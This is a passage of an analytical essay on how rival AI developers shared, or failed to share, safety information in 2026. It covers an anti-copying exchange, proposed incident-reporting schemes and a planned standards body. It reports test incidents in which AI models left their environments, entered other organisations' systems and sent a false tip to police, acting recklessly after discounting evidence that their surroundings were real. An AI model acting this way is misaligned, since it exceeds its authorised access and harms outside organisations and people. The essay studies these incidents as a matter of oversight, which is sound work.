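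In September 2026, more than a year after the first round, the companies were negotiating a second that would again cover only commercial models and bar each from keeping the other's data. The first round's success had made both willing to repeat the exercise, but apparently not to include unreleased models. Broader terms would be expected if trust deepened with each successful exchange.

### Copying as a common threat

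In April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum to share information about attempts at adversarial distillation, mainly by Chinese competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. Distillation means training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers, and developers often do this with their own models. They call it adversarial when an outsider collects the answers in bulk against the developer's terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part in the exchange. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

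The companies described copying as a danger to national security, since a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. A person familiar with US officials' findings told the newspaper's source that copying also deprived American developers of billions of dollars in profit each year. Anthropic had in February named three Chinese companies it held responsible, and OpenAI had sent Congress a memo about one of them, DeepSeek.

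Rivals have clear reasons to cooperate here. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a copier spreads its requests across three developers and each has an independent 60% chance of noticing. If any developer that notices warns the others, each developer's chance of finding out rises from 60% to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Sending a warning reveals only that someone is copying the developer, which is unlikely to embarrass it. The developer also benefits when its rivals block the copier, because the copier ends up with a weaker product to sell against all of them.

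The incentives for sharing an incident report are almost the opposite of those for the anti-copying exchange. The developer in the invented case would have to admit its own mistake, and it would gain only indirectly if its rivals then fixed their network settings. So the anti-copying exchange is poor evidence that the same companies would share near misses, even through the same channel.

Even in this exchange, the companies were unsure how much antitrust law let them share, according to people familiar with it who spoke to the newspaper. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on distillation in particular. In Adler and Barnett's terms, the arrangement may be no more than an alliance against an outside threat. The three developers faced the same threat, already had a legal framework, and did not need to agree on how to run their own tests.

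### Break-ins during tests in 2026

By July 2026 the Forum's members had been parties to their agreement for more than a year. Over the next three months, four of the six disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' systems. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the dates of the first disclosures, and The Straits Times gives the Australian dates in *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (September 2026). Fortune covered the police website in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

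| Developer | What its models did | How it came to light | When others knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Left a test environment in July and entered Hugging Face and other systems | Hugging Face noticed an intruder | Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16; OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 |
| OpenAI | Entered an Australian government health statistics portal in June | OpenAI found it in August while reviewing old records | The government heard on September 10 |
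| Anthropic | Entered three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests | Anthropic disclosed it | July 30 |
| Anthropic | Sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July | Anthropic disclosed it | Police complained of a two-month delay |
| Meta | Entered one company's system during a test | Meta confirmed it | August |
| Google | Entered three companies' systems | Google confirmed it | September |

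In early August, the UK government's AI Security Institute also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

As the hypothetical case assumed, several developers ran similar tests, and a mistake at one was a good sign that others had made a similar one. Anthropic traced what it disclosed in July to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which had left an environment connected to the internet. If any developer had known of such a fault earlier and told the others, some of the later break-ins might not have happened.

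It is not known whether any developer privately shared information about the summer's incidents. The three documents listed in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* date from May 2026 or earlier, so none covers them. The order of public disclosures suggests that companies learned from each other's announcements, as everyone else did. Anthropic disclosed its first break-ins nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for its own, and OpenAI also reviewed its old records after the Hugging Face incident. Once one developer had admitted a break-in, the others had a reason to look for their own and would attract less attention if they found any.

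In the Australian case, OpenAI's agent entered the portal in June, but the company didn't know until August, so it could not have warned anyone sooner, however much it trusted them. It first had to search its records. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said the review had involved 50 petabytes of data, with AI picking out material for people to examine. If its staff had noticed in June, they might have closed the gap before the July breach. Prompt sharing therefore depends on an internal norm of checking logs soon after a test, which no exchange agreement can supply by itself.

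What happened next may have mattered more for trust. The notice came 72 to 101 days after the break-in, depending on when in June the break-in happened. OpenAI had identified the breach at least ten days before it sent the notice, which went to a public mailbox. Lehane acknowledged that the company should have been faster. He promised to contact affected organisations as soon as OpenAI is confident that it has found an incident, but did not commit to a deadline.

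He also said that some governments want to be told immediately, while others want a thorough analysis first. Developers could disagree in the same way, and a consortium would have to settle the question in advance. If its members wait until they are confident, they will send fewer false alarms but leave their rivals running faulty tests for longer.

In the earlier example of six developers, an exchange lasts only if members detect soon enough that a company has failed to report an incident. A delay of about one quarter, as in the Australian case, would be short enough for most of the values in that example. But OpenAI found the June break-in only because the July one had prompted a search. Without Hugging Face's discovery, the delay could have been far longer, and until then OpenAI would not have known there was a June break-in to report or conceal.

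Anthropic has explained its break-ins as well as admitting them. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four of them and finds that the models had been told they were in a simulation, discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and pursued their tasks recklessly. Rivals should be least willing to share root-cause findings of this kind, yet Anthropic published this one. Public scrutiny, the harm to outsiders and the prospect of new laws probably mattered more than any trust in competitors. Anthropic could also explain the behaviour without revealing how it trains its models, so the finding may have been less valuable to a rival than a full account.

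Staff at competing companies may have been closer in their views than their employers were. Lau and colleagues describe a July 28 letter in which over 1,000 people who worked at the leading developers and other firms argued that society might need a way to gain time to deal with new risks. Someone who puts common values first would look for this kind of shared concern. But most of these employees don't decide when their company tells its rivals about a break-in.

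### A draft exchange without the companies most involved

The Hugging Face breach soon led to a proposal for a new consortium. In late July, Nvidia and other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance, and on August 4 some of its members published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) credits contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, among others. Had the proposed rules been in place, Hugging Face might have received an explanation of the breach sooner.

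The Exchange would collect confidential reports of incidents and near misses, look for failures that recur and recommend ways to prevent them. Members would have to report when an AI system enters someone else's system without permission, exposes confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects that it has no authority to do so. They would also report certain near misses. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive describe the proposed timetable:

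- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of data.
- They send the Exchange an initial confidential report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where security and legal constraints allow.
- They report on repairs within 90 days.

The developer in the invented case could offer as an excuse the belief that the environment was simulated. Under the draft rules, such a belief may explain an incident, but "it does not remove the duty to report it". Members would also have to preserve the agent's prompts, actions and permissions so that analysts could reconstruct what happened. This would set a common norm for keeping records without requiring members to agree on when to stop a test.

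Suppose OpenAI had belonged to the Exchange and identified the Australian breach on August 31. If the reporting period started that day, its confidential report would have been due on September 4, six days before it wrote to the Australian government.

Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that the plan follows NASA's reporting system for pilots. He also compared the harness, another name for an agent's scaffold, to a flight recorder, because it captures everything the agent does. These schemes differ, since pilots choose what to tell NASA, while a flight recorder supplies evidence even when nobody wants to confess. The Exchange would ask for detail like a flight recorder's and a public report within a month, but the draft includes no safe harbour. Boitano's colleague Julien Soriano said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Their support is weak evidence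 that they would file damaging reports, because nobody has yet had to file one under the draft.

The main difficulty is membership. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that the alliance listed more than 100 organisations by October, including Microsoft and Mistral, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. These are the four developers whose models broke into real systems that summer, so they hold much of the data the Exchange needs. Asked why OpenAI had not joined, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said hundreds of companies were waiting for approval, but he didn't say whether OpenAI was one of them.

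The absent companies may have stayed out for reasons that have little to do with trust. They already have the Forum, and the alliance campaigns for open AI models, which compete with the products most of them sell. Nvidia also has its own interest. Weatherford said the company was trying to "get in front of" a debate about new laws, as one would expect of self-regulation under the threat of legislation.

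The Exchange was not yet working, and the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presents it as a request for comments. But the Exchange's emphasis on near misses is promising. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Infosecurity Magazine that near misses would be the most valuable to share, because nobody publishes accounts of an agent that probes a boundary and fails to get past it.

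### A standards authority still in planning

Most of the alliance's members were outside the small group of leading developers. Three companies in that group, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were discussing a standards body of their own. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the talks began before Amodei publicly called for coordination on September 12, 2026. OpenAI confirmed three days later that the work was under way, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

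By late September the project had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had not yet created it when The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described the plan on September 24, but they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. No credible report of a launch had appeared by early December, so it is best regarded as a plan, although some accounts imply that it already exists.

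The founders modeled the new authority on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that they first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The comparison with FINRA is weaker without that oversight, because a federal agency supervises how FINRA fines and expels brokers. Nobody has yet set out what the new authority could do to a developer that broke its rules.

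According to 李's Chinese account of the same reporting, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, set standards for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself, or how it would divide that work with the government's testing centre.

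Its incident standards could be more useful to a data pool than its tests. If three leading developers defined an escape the same way and kept the same records, their figures would be much easier to compare. They would be agreeing on these norms after they had already begun to share data through the Forum.

Membership is also unsettled. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to fall under the first round of assessments, but might later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry feared that the authority would become a barrier to entry. Someone who had worked with the Forum doubted the authority for another reason, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new organisation.

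The government is influencing the plan without supervising it. According to 李, the White House told the three companies to agree on industry standards before it would take further steps. The administration's separate accord with six companies has since become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that in December the signatories agreed to announce by the end of the month how they would implement controls that, among other things, keep models from entering outside systems in unexpected ways. This is close to a common internal norm on the same failure that embarrassed four developers over the summer.

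Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, joined six countries in the Paris call for AI safety and security and committed to some independent testing and to early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. A pledge to give early warnings does little to specify what a company must send or when.

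### Which view each episode supports

| Episode | What came first | View it supports most |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A public collection, with no protection or reserved benefits for contributors | Institutions before trust, since it lacked the features that make sharing worthwhile |
| Forum agreement | A White House commitment, small briefings and a year of legal work | Institutions before trust, with help from government |
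| Tests of each other's models | Separate tests, released models and a chance to reply in kind | Institutions before trust, in the form of simple reciprocity |
| Anti-copying exchange | The Forum's channel and a shared commercial threat | Institutions before trust |
| Break-ins of 2026 | An agreement, but monitoring that missed serious events | Outside authority and verification first |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange | A draft, without the developers that have most to report | None yet |
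| Standards Authority | Serious incidents, existing exchange and White House pressure | Outside authority first, if it launches and can check its members |

Every confirmed exchange began without common internal norms, which counts against the strict claim that developers must adopt such norms before they share anything. However, developers mostly shared the kinds of data that expose the sender least: jailbreaks, tests of released models and warnings about outsiders. The record therefore also fits the narrower view that trust must come first for near misses and root-cause findings. The main exception is Anthropic's public account of its break-ins, which it released under pressure that had little to do with trust between rivals.

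People who want rivals to share little can cite the exclusion of unreleased models from the tests and the legal doubts that limited the anti-copying exchange. The break-ins are harder to reconcile with their position, because four competitors had similar failures within a few months, and a timely warning about a test environment would have revealed little about any competitor's models to the others.
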